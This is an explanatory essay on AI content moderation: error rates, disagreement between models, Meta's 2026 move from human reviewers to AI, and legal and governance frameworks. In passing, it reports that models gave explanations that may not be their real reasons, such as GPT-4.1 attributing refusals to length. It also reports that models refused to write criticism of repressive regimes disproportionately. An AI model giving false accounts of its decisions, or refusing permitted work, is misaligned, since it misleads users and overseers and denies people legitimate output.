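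| Permitted posts wrongly flagged | Permitted posts removed | Share of removals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990,000 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 999,000 | 53% |
| 0.01% | 99,900 | 10% |

A rate of 0.1% is realistic for a single rule. TechRound reports that bullying made up 0.07–0.08% of the content people viewed on Facebook in early 2025, and violent and graphic material about 0.09%. (These figures count views and leave out posts that Meta had already removed, so the share among all new posts could differ.)

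The 92% figure is not an estimate for any actual platform. Companies can raise the threshold for automatic removal and look first where violations are common. If users report a million posts and 20% of them break the rule, the same system removes 180,000 violations and 8,000 permitted posts, so only about 4% of its removals are wrong. A system that works well on reported posts can therefore remove a great many permitted posts by mistake when a platform applies it to every post.

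### Equally accurate models that disagree

An accuracy score also doesn't show which posts a system gets wrong. Two models that each judge 90 out of 100 posts correctly might make the same ten mistakes, or they might err on entirely different posts and so disagree about 20 of them.

In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this disagreement is due to chance. They trained a toxicity-detection model 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a widely used published model. For 34% of the test texts, at least two of these versions disagreed on whether the text was toxic. When they repeated the experiment with 16 versions of another model, the figure was 24%.

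These percentages depend on how many versions the researchers compared, because a text counts as contested if even one version disagrees with the rest. Two versions picked at random disagreed on 8.3% of texts in the first experiment and 6.9% in the second. Gomez and colleagues compare this disagreement to a judge flipping a coin, but the split on a typical contested text was far from even, with about 5 of the 35 versions in the minority.

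The texts were also unusually difficult, since several of the collections were designed to fool automatic detectors. The published model classified only 58% of the texts in one collection correctly. Ordinary posts would produce less disagreement. But the versions also disagreed about some texts that human annotators had labeled unanimously, so ambiguity doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The author of a removed post can't find out whether another training run would have left it up.

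Whether a post is flagged can depend more on which company's system checks it than on random variation. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Perspective API, on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Each sentence combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase, and some added a call for action. This let the researchers test the same insult against different groups. Mistral's systems were the strictest, while GPT-4o and Perspective were more measured. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the systems agreed most about insults based on sexual orientation, race and gender, and least about those based on education, class and personal interests.

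Petrova (2025) explains in *AI hate speech detectors show major inconsistencies, new study reveals* that several of the models also applied different thresholds to different groups. A mild insult might count as hate speech against one group, while only a much harsher one would count against another. Some of these differences reflect policy rather than error, because companies can reasonably disagree about whether "woke people" need the same protection as a racial minority. A platform that uses a company's model also adopts that company's policy, possibly without noticing.

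### When one model replaces many moderators

Suppose 10,000 people post versions of a joke that the rules allow, and 14% of moderators would wrongly remove it. If a large staff shares the work, about 1,400 of the jokes would be removed. Someone who loses a post can try again and will probably get a different moderator. If one model judges every post, it will remove nearly all of the jokes or nearly none.

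If the chance of choosing a model that would remove the joke is also 14%, the expected loss is again 1,400 posts. But now everyone who tells that kind of joke is affected at the same time, and a second review by the same model is likely to repeat the mistake. If rival platforms use the same model, moving to one of them doesn't help either. Gomez and colleagues borrow the term "algorithmic leviathan" for a system with this much control over people's rights. A consistent mistake also homogenises expression, because it can remove a whole way of speaking from what the public reads.

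Uniformity also has advantages. People who post similar things get similar treatment, which a large human workforce struggles to provide. Outsiders can find a consistent mistake more easily, and the company can correct it for everyone at once, but only if someone notices it and can reach a person with the authority to change the system.

### Dialects, slurs and other languages

Such errors have historically affected particular groups. Mazzoni and Failla note in their review that earlier researchers found toxicity classifiers gave disproportionately high scores to dialects and identity terms. One cause was the training labels, because when annotators misread a dialect, a classifier trained on their labels will learn the same mistakes. Gomez and colleagues cite research on groups whose posts are removed because of how they talk, including *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, a 2021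 paper on the risks to LGBTQ users.

AI systems, including general-purpose models, disagree about how to treat slurs in positive sentences. Fasching and Lelkes tested sentences that paired a slur with praise, such as "All [slur] are great people". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation tool treated the slur as harmful regardless of the rest of the sentence, while other systems gave more weight to the praise. The stricter approach can silence people who use a reclaimed slur (a former insult that a group now uses for itself), but giving more weight to praise can let bigots use slurs as long as they phrase them as compliments.

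*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed language, found that group members asked to label examples disagreed too much to produce one reliable set of labels. The study recommends treating the disagreement as information and considering smaller models for particular communities. Such models would reduce the risk of the same mistake being made in every community, but somebody would still have to decide which community a post belongs to.

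There is less evidence about languages other than English. Neumann and colleagues cite weaker performance in other languages as one reason platforms don't yet widely let these models work alone, but they give no figures. The seven-system comparison covered only English. *PluRule* covers nine languages, but its headline score combines them. Meta (2026) says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier coverage was about 80 languages. Its announcement gives no error rates for any language, so it doesn't show how accurate the systems are in Amharic or Tagalog, for example.

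### How good human moderators are

AI moderation should be compared with how human moderators perform, and they often disagree. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, analysed 4.3 million decisions by moderators in 24 Reddit communities over five years. In about one case in seven, one moderator removed a comment and another approved it. The communities were mostly political or controversial, which probably raised the figure, but it also misses disagreements that would have emerged if a second moderator had reviewed the comment.

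Automation caused many of the disputes. Nearly half involved a bot, and in 93% of the cases where a bot acted first and a person last, the person immediately reversed the bot's removal. These bots predate ChatGPT, and some simply searched for forbidden words, so their record is weak evidence about today's models. But Alipour and colleagues also tested modern language models and found that they did worse on disputed cases than on undisputed ones. The cases that are hard for models are therefore also hard for moderators, which weakens the argument that a person would easily catch a model's mistakes.

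Human review also harms the reviewers. Moderators look at abuse and violence for a living, often for low pay at outside contractors. RMIT University's *The Repost* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to provide counselling in a 2020 legal settlement and lets reviewers blur images or remove the colour. It also reports that a recent Australian study questioned whether these techniques work. A model that recognises another copy of a violent video spares a reviewer from watching it, which is the strongest reason to automate even if accuracy stays the same.

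Automation shifts some of the harm of moderation to the people who label distressing material to train and test the models. One man who tested safety limits for Meta described "days on end pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile", according to RMIT University. Moderators who lose their jobs to automation are also harmed, even if the work was traumatic.

### Meta's shift in 2026

Meta offers the largest current test of these trade-offs. WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reports that in 2025 the company said language models were starting to do better than people in "select policy areas". On 19 March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) lists Accenture among the companies that had supplied moderators.

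Meta said that in early tests its new AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. Meta promised to introduce each system only after it had consistently beaten existing methods. It said people would still play a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

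The *Financial Times* reported that language models had taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people at Meta, and that the company planned to raise this to more than 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* summarises the report, including insiders' view that Meta mainly wants to save billions of dollars to help pay for its AI investments. Meta denies this and says its aim is better quality. It says its tests show that the models make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations.

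Some employees disagree. One told the *Financial Times* that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout (The Decoder, *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*). In November, staff described the change to the *Guardian* as a "mess". *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports their complaints that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get a wrong decision corrected. Meta replied with the same 13% and 10% figures and said people can appeal.

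Both sides could be right. For example, human moderators might make 1,000 mistakes, 900 in widely spoken languages and 100 in smaller ones. If AI cut the first number by a fifth, to 720, and raised the second by half, to 150, the total would fall 13%, to 870, but speakers of the smaller languages would get a much worse service.

The mistakes in Meta's figure could also be permitted posts removed, violations missed or both. If the figure is a rate per decision, the total number of mistakes would still rise once AI made about 15% more decisions than people had (1 / 0.87 = 1.15). The figure depends, too, on who decided which verdicts were correct. Meta trained its models on past decisions by human reviewers, so if the test treated similar decisions as correct, a model could score well by repeating the reviewers' errors.

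The staff accounts are good evidence that certain failures happen, but a poor guide to how often. Employees hear about the cases that went wrong, and those whose teams are shrinking have reasons to be critical, just as Meta has reasons to publish flattering averages.

### What would settle the dispute

An outside auditor could randomly sample posts that Meta's AI removed and posts it left up, and give them to human moderators working at their normal speed. Specialists who speak each post's language would then decide the case without knowing what the AI or the moderators had decided. Meta would have to report wrongful removals and missed violations separately, for each rule and language.

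An audit comparing the error rates of AI and human moderators would need large samples. If people are wrong in 10% of removals and AI in 8.7%, which is 13% fewer, an auditor would need roughly 8,000 removals from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing them separately in each language would take about that many for every language. Missed violations are even harder to measure. If they make up 0.1% of posts, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten, so the auditor would have to sample suspicious posts more heavily and adjust the totals to account for this.

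Meta has also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Auditors can learn little about one model from results for the other, so they would have to start again after such a switch.

Meta could test what the employees say by publishing how many removals per thousand it reversed in each language before and after the change, and how long each correction took. The number of reversals alone would mislead, because it would fall if users could no longer reach anyone who can help, making the system appear to have improved.

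## How AI content moderation should be governed

Figures on reversed removals would show how well Meta's AI applies Meta's rules, but not whether the rules are fair, since a platform can enforce an unfair rule perfectly. Many lawyers and campaigners judge the rules using a test from international human rights law.

### The human-rights test

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, protects everyone's freedom to share and receive information and ideas. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) sets out when a government may limit that freedom. The limit must be based on a law that is public and clear. Its purpose must be to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals. It must also be necessary and proportionate, which means that it achieves that purpose and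 that no milder measure would achieve it.

Suppose a freelance reporter in Brussels posts a photograph of a leaflet in which an armed group claims responsibility for bombing a market. The reporter adds in Arabic that two witnesses dispute this. The platform bans "support for or representation of" terrorist groups. A language model removes the post within seconds, and the software locks the reporter's account for a week.

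The rule already has a clarity problem. People must be able to tell from a rule what they may do, but "representation" could cover any photograph of a leaflet. If the platform moderates by prompt, the model may also be following detailed instructions that the reporter has never seen. Neumann and colleagues note that some moderators prefer to keep their prompts private because publishing them would make evasion easier. That worry is reasonable, but Kaye (2018), then the UN's independent expert on free expression, says in *Report of the Special Rapporteur* that restrictions adopted in secret fail this part of the test.

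The aim is easier to defend, because preventing terrorist recruitment protects public order and other people's lives. (Keeping advertisers comfortable is not on the list.)

The removal clearly fails the necessity test. The committee asks for a "direct and immediate connection" between what someone said and the threat, and a post that casts doubt on the group's boast has no obvious connection to the next attack. The platform could have blurred the leaflet or put a warning over it. The Carter Center's *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, an extract from a later UN report on hate speech, lists other alternatives, such as showing a post to fewer people or cutting off its advertising income. Locking the account makes things worse, since the committee says that counter-terrorism measures should not penalise journalists for legitimate work.

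The same reasoning applies to a whole system. If more than half of its removals are mistakes, automatic removal may be disproportionate even if the rule is sensible.

The committee also expects whoever restricts speech to justify each restriction individually. Language models could help by writing a separate explanation for every removal, but the explanation may not be the real reason, as with the refusals that GPT-4.1 attributed to length.

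### How far the test binds companies

The treaty binds states, not companies. The committee says states must also protect people from private interference with their free expression, but only to the extent that the right can apply between private parties. For companies, the main standard is the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not binding.

Kaye wants companies to write the human-rights test into their terms of service anyway, because national laws differ too much to serve a worldwide user base and because a company that follows human rights law can more easily justify refusing a government's demand to censor. ECNL (2025), a European non-profit law centre, makes a similar case for AI moderation, adding that human rights law includes a right to a remedy. When Kaye wrote, few companies applied such principles, and most of those that did used them only in dealing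 with governments.

Meta has gone furthest by setting up the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews some of its decisions. SMEX (2026), a digital rights group based in Lebanon, notes that the Board often relies on the human-rights test. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but only has to respond to its policy recommendations.

People who agree on the human-rights test can still disagree about how it applies to a particular post. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticises the Board's ruling on a German post that linked immigration to sexual crimes. The Board read the post as an attack on immigrants in general, while Cato thinks it was more plausibly a complaint about asylum policy, backed by official statistics. Cato also objects that the Board urged Meta to drop its presumption that an unclear post is allowed. A language model prompted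 with the human-rights test would have to make the same kind of judgement millions of times a day.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) makes part of the test binding on companies. Article 14 requires platforms to enforce their terms proportionately, with due regard for users' freedom of expression. Other articles give the reporter in Brussels specific rights and give tools to people who want to check the system as a whole.

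| Article | What the platform must do | Weak point in the reporter's case |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Explain the removal, including whether it used automation | A stock sentence may be all the reporter gets |
| 15 and 42 | Publish indicators of accuracy and the possible error rate of automated moderation; the largest platforms must break these down by official EU language | Arabic is not an official EU language |
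| 20 | Hear complaints free of charge for six months, without deciding them by automation alone | The human reviewer may simply confirm what the AI decided |
| 21 | Engage with a certified outside body if the user takes the dispute there | The body's decision isn't binding |
| 34, 35 and 37 | If it is very large, assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to free expression, and pay for an independent audit | The company writes the first assessment itself |
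| 40 | If it is very large, give approved researchers data for studying those risks | Approval takes time, and the news is old by then |

"Very large" means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The duty to explain covers demotion as well as deletion, so a platform can't avoid it by ranking a post low in the feed instead of deleting it.

Error-rate reporting could answer many of the questions about Meta's new systems, but the act doesn't define the error rate. If a system wrongly flags one permitted post in a thousand, a company could accurately report an error rate of 0.1%, the share of permitted posts it flags. It could just as accurately report the share of its removals that are wrong, which was 53% in the earlier example and would cause much more alarm.

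The act's clearest limit on AI moderation is the right to a human decision on complaints. How much this helps depends on how the person reviews the complaint. A reviewer who reads Arabic and has ten minutes might notice that the post disputes the leaflet, while one who sees a machine translation and a "confirm" button probably won't.

The certified outside dispute settlement bodies handled more than 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms. The bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. This shows that the platforms' own appeals had left many mistakes standing. It isn't an estimate of how often platforms are wrong, because people mostly pursue disputes they expect to win.

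In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the act, ordering X to pay €120 million. The fine was for misleading blue check marks, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers, not for wrongful removals. A preliminary finding against Meta two months earlier was closer to the reporter's problem. The Commission objected that people appealing on Facebook and Instagram could not explain themselves or submit evidence, and this reporter's case depends entirely on an explanation.

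Voluntary commitments have held up less well. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that every platform has withdrawn from its commitment under the EU's code on disinformation to help fund an independent body giving researchers access to data.

### Moderation as a company's own speech

American law takes the opposite approach. The First Amendment restrains the government, so the reporter could not use it to challenge a platform's decision, though the platform can use it to challenge a law that tells it how to moderate.

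In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could moderate users' posts and required them to explain removals to the people affected. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court sent the cases over both laws back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in protected expression, much like a newspaper editor, when it compiles a feed by choosing what to remove and promote according to its own standards. Texas could not override those choices simply to get a better balance of views. The Court did not decide whether the required explanations were too great a burden, so it is unclear whether an American version of the EU's Article 17 would be constitutional.

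Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about automation. She doubted that a person with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" to remove hateful content and a language model works out what "hateful" means.

The answer may depend on how detailed the prompt is. A company that writes 20 pages on what counts as hatred, tests them and corrects the model's verdicts has made the choices that the model applies, while one that writes "remove hateful content" has left most of them to whoever trained the model. The difference is large because commercial systems vary a good deal in what they treat as hate speech. On this reading, companies would have a legal reason to keep people involved in setting policy, but not to hear individual appeals.

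Courts have since addressed Barrett's doubts without settling them. In May 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. In September 2025, a federal appeals court refused to fully block California's restrictions on personalised feeds for children, reasoning that whether such a feed is expressive depends on how it works. Neither case involved an AI system that removes posts.

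### Does EU law reach AI that slants users' text?

People can at least see when their post has been removed. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that EU law hardly applies when an AI system instead slants people's writing or the context around it, so the practice is "still legal".

Tsirtsis and colleagues go through the EU's AI Act article by article. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested their models (Article 53), but it is unclear whether they must test for slant or disclose it. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations must also assess and reduce systemic risks (Article 55), but Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that a biased edit would count as a systemic risk. Stricter rules cover systems intended to influence votes, but a "polish my post" button isn't intended for that. Article 50 requires whoever publishes AI-generated text on matters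 of public interest to disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. That duty is unlikely to fall on a platform whose users publish their own edited posts.

The paper's description of the AI Act as not yet in force is out of date. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could therefore repeat the editing tests itself. But these powers enforce existing duties, none of which mentions slant, so the paper's argument still holds on this point.

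The claim that slant can never be a systemic risk is less certain. The act's definition covers foreseeable harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, and Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge in a note that its preamble mentions harmful bias and threats to democratic values. A bigger obstacle to counting slant as a systemic risk is that the risk must be specific to the most capable models, but small models such as Llama 3.1 8B produced some of the largest slants in the editing tests. The act's voluntary code of practice lists "harmful manipulation", but describes it as a strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, which would exclude accidental slant.

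The Digital Services Act offers a better route. Its Article 34 covers "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on civic discourse, wording that does not require the content to be false or the harm to have already happened. The largest platforms must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on such risks. Regulators could reasonably ask X whether it assessed "Explain this post", the feature in which one guideline gave Grok's claims a pro-life lean. A court might still find the evidence of harm too weak, as Tsirtsis and colleagues expect. The act's platform duties also may not apply to a separate chatbot that someone uses to polish a post before pasting it into X.

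So the claim is largely right about the AI Act but too strong about features built into very large platforms. Researchers could also use Article 40 to ask a platform how many users accept its AI's edits unchanged, which could replace the assumed number in the simulations of opinion.

Kuenzler and Schmid (2025) reach a similar view of the law in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*. They find that both acts deal with slanted output mainly as a by-product of rules about safety and illegal content, and they recommend adding competition policy and ongoing oversight of how companies design their products. Competition would make it harder for one company's instructions to reach everyone, but it would do less about a slant that rival models share, and most of the editing biases ran in the same direction across model families.

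### The Oversight Board's unfinished principles

The Oversight Board is working on guidance for every company that moderates with language models. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on 1 October, promises "key principles" in its subtitle but contains none yet. It announces a research project and asks for public comments on six subjects:

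- how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers
- how to design such systems, including when to pass a post to a person
- how to let a model consider context without introducing bias or invented facts
- how well models handle languages with little training data, and images, video and audio
- what to tell users, and how appeals should work
- how to test and audit the systems

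The report will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. That should make it better informed than outside research, though readers may not be able to check its claims. Meta also funds the Board through a trust.

Earlier statements suggest where the Board is heading. The Oversight Board (2024) wanted companies to build human rights into moderation tools from the start, because systems are so hard to overhaul once they run at massive scale. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, written after Meta's announcement in March 2026, the Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) called for regular audits based on actual performance. They also wanted Meta to publish its test results across different cultures and conflict zones, and to accept independent oversight. They worried that models would in effect decide what people may say "without human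 rights considerations necessarily at their core".

The co-chairs wanted the same independent oversight whether people or AI did the moderating, and did not insist that a person make each decision. But Neumann and colleagues would allow models only to assist human decisions. EFF, the digital rights group, agrees with them and adds that people should decide every appeal. The disagreement matters most for the millions of easy cases, such as repeated spam, where having a person decide on every post would be expensive and change little.

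In an early comment, CyberWell (2026), which tracks antisemitism online, complained about inconsistent enforcement against accounts with large followings that repeatedly spread hate. A more accurate model wouldn't fix that if the company chose to be lenient with popular accounts.

### Companies, checked by audits and appeals

The best argument for leaving decisions with platforms is that only they see every post, and they can correct a systematic mistake for everyone within hours. Outside checks might follow EFF's recommendations, under which companies would disclose when they use automation, audit it for bias (especially in conflict zones and less-resourced languages), hold their suppliers to the same standards and publish assessments of their own effect on human rights.

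The longest-running trial is the Oversight Board. Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by December 2025, according to the company's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). The Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* reports that Meta has implemented 75% of its recommendations. That is a respectable record, but both Meta and the Board have an interest in the arrangement looking successful, and a recommendation to clarify a sentence counts as much as one to change a policy.

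The main objection to Meta's Oversight Board is that Meta decides when to listen to it. Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks* reports that Meta did not consult the Board before making sweeping changes to moderation in 2025.

Appeals also help only the people who make them. If a system wrongly removes 1,000 posts, 100 authors appeal and reviewers restore 80 of those posts, 920 mistakes remain. A platform that offers only appeals will learn mostly about mistakes that affect users who are confident, persistent and fluent in the language of the form. An audit that samples removals at random would also find the kinds of mistake that nobody contests.

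### Courts and regulators, and the risk of over-removal

Courts and regulators can force a company to hand over evidence and change its behaviour, which no panel of advisers can do. At least in democracies, they also answer to laws that the public can change. But courts are slow, and a large platform creates far more disputes than they could hear, so in practice the company has to apply the law in its own decisions.

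That creates the strongest objection to broad legal duties. Suppose a company pays a fine F whenever it leaves up an illegal post and loses an amount c, in annoyed users, whenever it removes a legal one. If p is the chance that a post is illegal, removing it is cheaper when:

p × F > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (c + F)

If the fine for leaving up an illegal post is 99 times the cost of wrongly removing a legal one, the company saves money by deleting any post with more than a 1% chance of being illegal. This gives it a reason to delete legal posts even if nobody there wants censorship. AI makes this easier because a model can estimate the probability for every post and delete at almost no cost.

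Kaye had this problem in mind when criticising Germany's 2017 network enforcement law, which set short deadlines for removing illegal posts and heavy penalties for missing them. In Freedex's *Governments and internet companies fail to meet challenges of online hate* (2019), Kaye also warned that new liability laws were "increasing the power of those same private actors over public norms".

Vague laws also invite political control. Kaye's 2018 report cites Chinese bans on "false" information that disturbs the social or economic order, and Kenyan election guidelines that required platforms to take down accounts spreading "undesirable political contents" within 24 hours. With AI, such pressure might spread beyond the country that applies it. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested models from Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. According to MLex's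 *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026), the models refused to write political criticism of repressive regimes more than twice as often as they refused to write it of more democratic ones. The Board calls this "censorship by proxy". The ratio doesn't show how common refusals were. A model that refuses to write criticism might still leave it online, but a platform that moderates with such a model should check whether it does.

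A legal duty to remove "harmful" posts quickly encourages platforms to err towards deletion, while duties to explain removals, measure mistakes and hear appeals help people challenge wrongful removals. The EU's Digital Services Act leans towards the second kind of duty, and its largest fines punish failures of process. But a platform can still lose its legal immunity if it learns of an illegal post and leaves it up, while a wrongful deletion carries no comparable risk, so platforms keep some incentive to delete too much. EFF goes further than the EU and wants lawmakers to avoid any law that in effect requires automated moderation.

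### Communities, users and citizens' panels

The best argument for letting communities write their own rules is that they know things a global platform can't, such as whether a word is an insult or a greeting among their members. This fits the finding that AI systems enforce common rules better than local ones. The usual objection is that communities can be unfair to their own minorities. Communities also disagree internally. On Reddit, moderators in the same communities contradicted each other in about one case in seven.

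Meta's Community Notes is a related trial in which users write corrections that appear when enough people who normally disagree rate them helpful. Engadget reports that the Board urged Meta to withhold the feature from countries with armed conflict or high polarisation. Corrections may be most valuable in these countries, but agreement across groups is also hardest to reach there, or easiest for an organised group to fake.

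Another answer is to let each reader choose a filter. Nobody then has to decide for everyone, and a person who can't bear pictures of violence can hide them without preventing others from seeing evidence of a war crime. Language models make the idea more practical because a reader could write the rule in ordinary words, such as "hide gore, but show me news reports about it." Since 2024, Bluesky has let users subscribe to labelling services run by other people, which shows that the technology works but not that most people would change the default.

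Personal filters protect the reader of a post but not the person it is about. If someone posts a stranger's home address with a threat, the stranger can hide the post from their own screen, but other people can still see it. Personal filters also share a weakness with models that adapt to each user's politics, since people may filter out whatever contradicts their views.

Citizens' panels bring together a cross-section of the public, give them time and information, and ask them to recommend a rule. They suit questions that have no technical answer, such as whether it is worse for a platform to delete some news reports or leave up some propaganda. Meta and Stanford University ran a trial in 2022 in which about 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed how to handle bullying in virtual reality. The trial showed that deliberation on this scale is possible. But Meta chose the question and was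 free to ignore the answer, which is the main objection to panels without legal power.

A panel can't meet for every post, so Mitchell Gordon and colleagues at Stanford (2022) built a classifier that predicts how individual annotators would judge a comment. A platform can then choose whose views make up the "jury". When moderators and other practitioners chose more diverse juries, 14% of the verdicts changed. The verdicts rely on predicted rather than actual opinions, but the method makes explicit whose views count, a choice that is usually implicit in a classifier's training data.

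### The reporter's post under each answer

Reporting on extremism is a hard case because the same image can be propaganda or evidence. Kaye's report contrasts it with child sexual abuse material, which software can find by matching copies of known images. A leaflet from an armed group has to be judged in context. According to leaked Meta documents cited by EFF, the company's terrorism-detection algorithms wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". That is presumably a share of the algorithms' deletions, not of all nonviolent Arabic posts. The figure predates today's models, but it is still a reason to worry about the Brussels reporter.

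| Who decides | What probably happens to the post | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company, with audits and appeals | A reviewer restores it after an appeal | The news is old, and reporters who didn't appeal stay silenced |
| Courts and regulators | A ruling restores it and sets a precedent | It takes months, and a vague law on "glorifying" terrorism makes the company delete more |
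| The community | A forum for Arabic-speaking journalists keeps it up | A forum of the group's supporters keeps its recruitment posts up too |
| Each reader | It stays up, and people who don't want to see it filter it out | So does the original leaflet, for readers who admire the group |
| A citizens' panel | A new rule exempts reporting that doesn't endorse the group | Someone still has to apply the exemption to this post |

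Human reviewers can fail to catch moderation errors even when they follow procedure. In January 2022, an Urdu-language newspaper in India reported on Facebook that the Taliban had promised to reopen schools for girls. Meta's software flagged the post, a reviewer removed it, and a second reviewer rejected the newspaper's appeal. Meta restored the post months later, only after the Oversight Board took up the case. The Board issued its ruling that September.

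Speed matters more here than who makes the final decision. Under the European Media Freedom Act, a separate EU law, very large platforms that want to restrict a recognised media outlet's post for breaking their terms must normally give reasons first and allow 24 hours for a reply. This rule, in force since August 2025, would have suited the Urdu newspaper if it had been in Europe. But freelancers may not qualify, and propagandists will try to pass as media outlets.

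A platform could extend the same idea to other users by sorting posts by how much harm a mistake would do. If the model detected an exact copy of a recruitment video posted without comment, the software could remove it at once. If the post included the poster's own words about the group, the software could blur the image and stop recommending the post until someone who reads the language had reviewed it. The platform would have to pay enough Arabic and Urdu readers to keep that wait short, and regulators could check whether it did.
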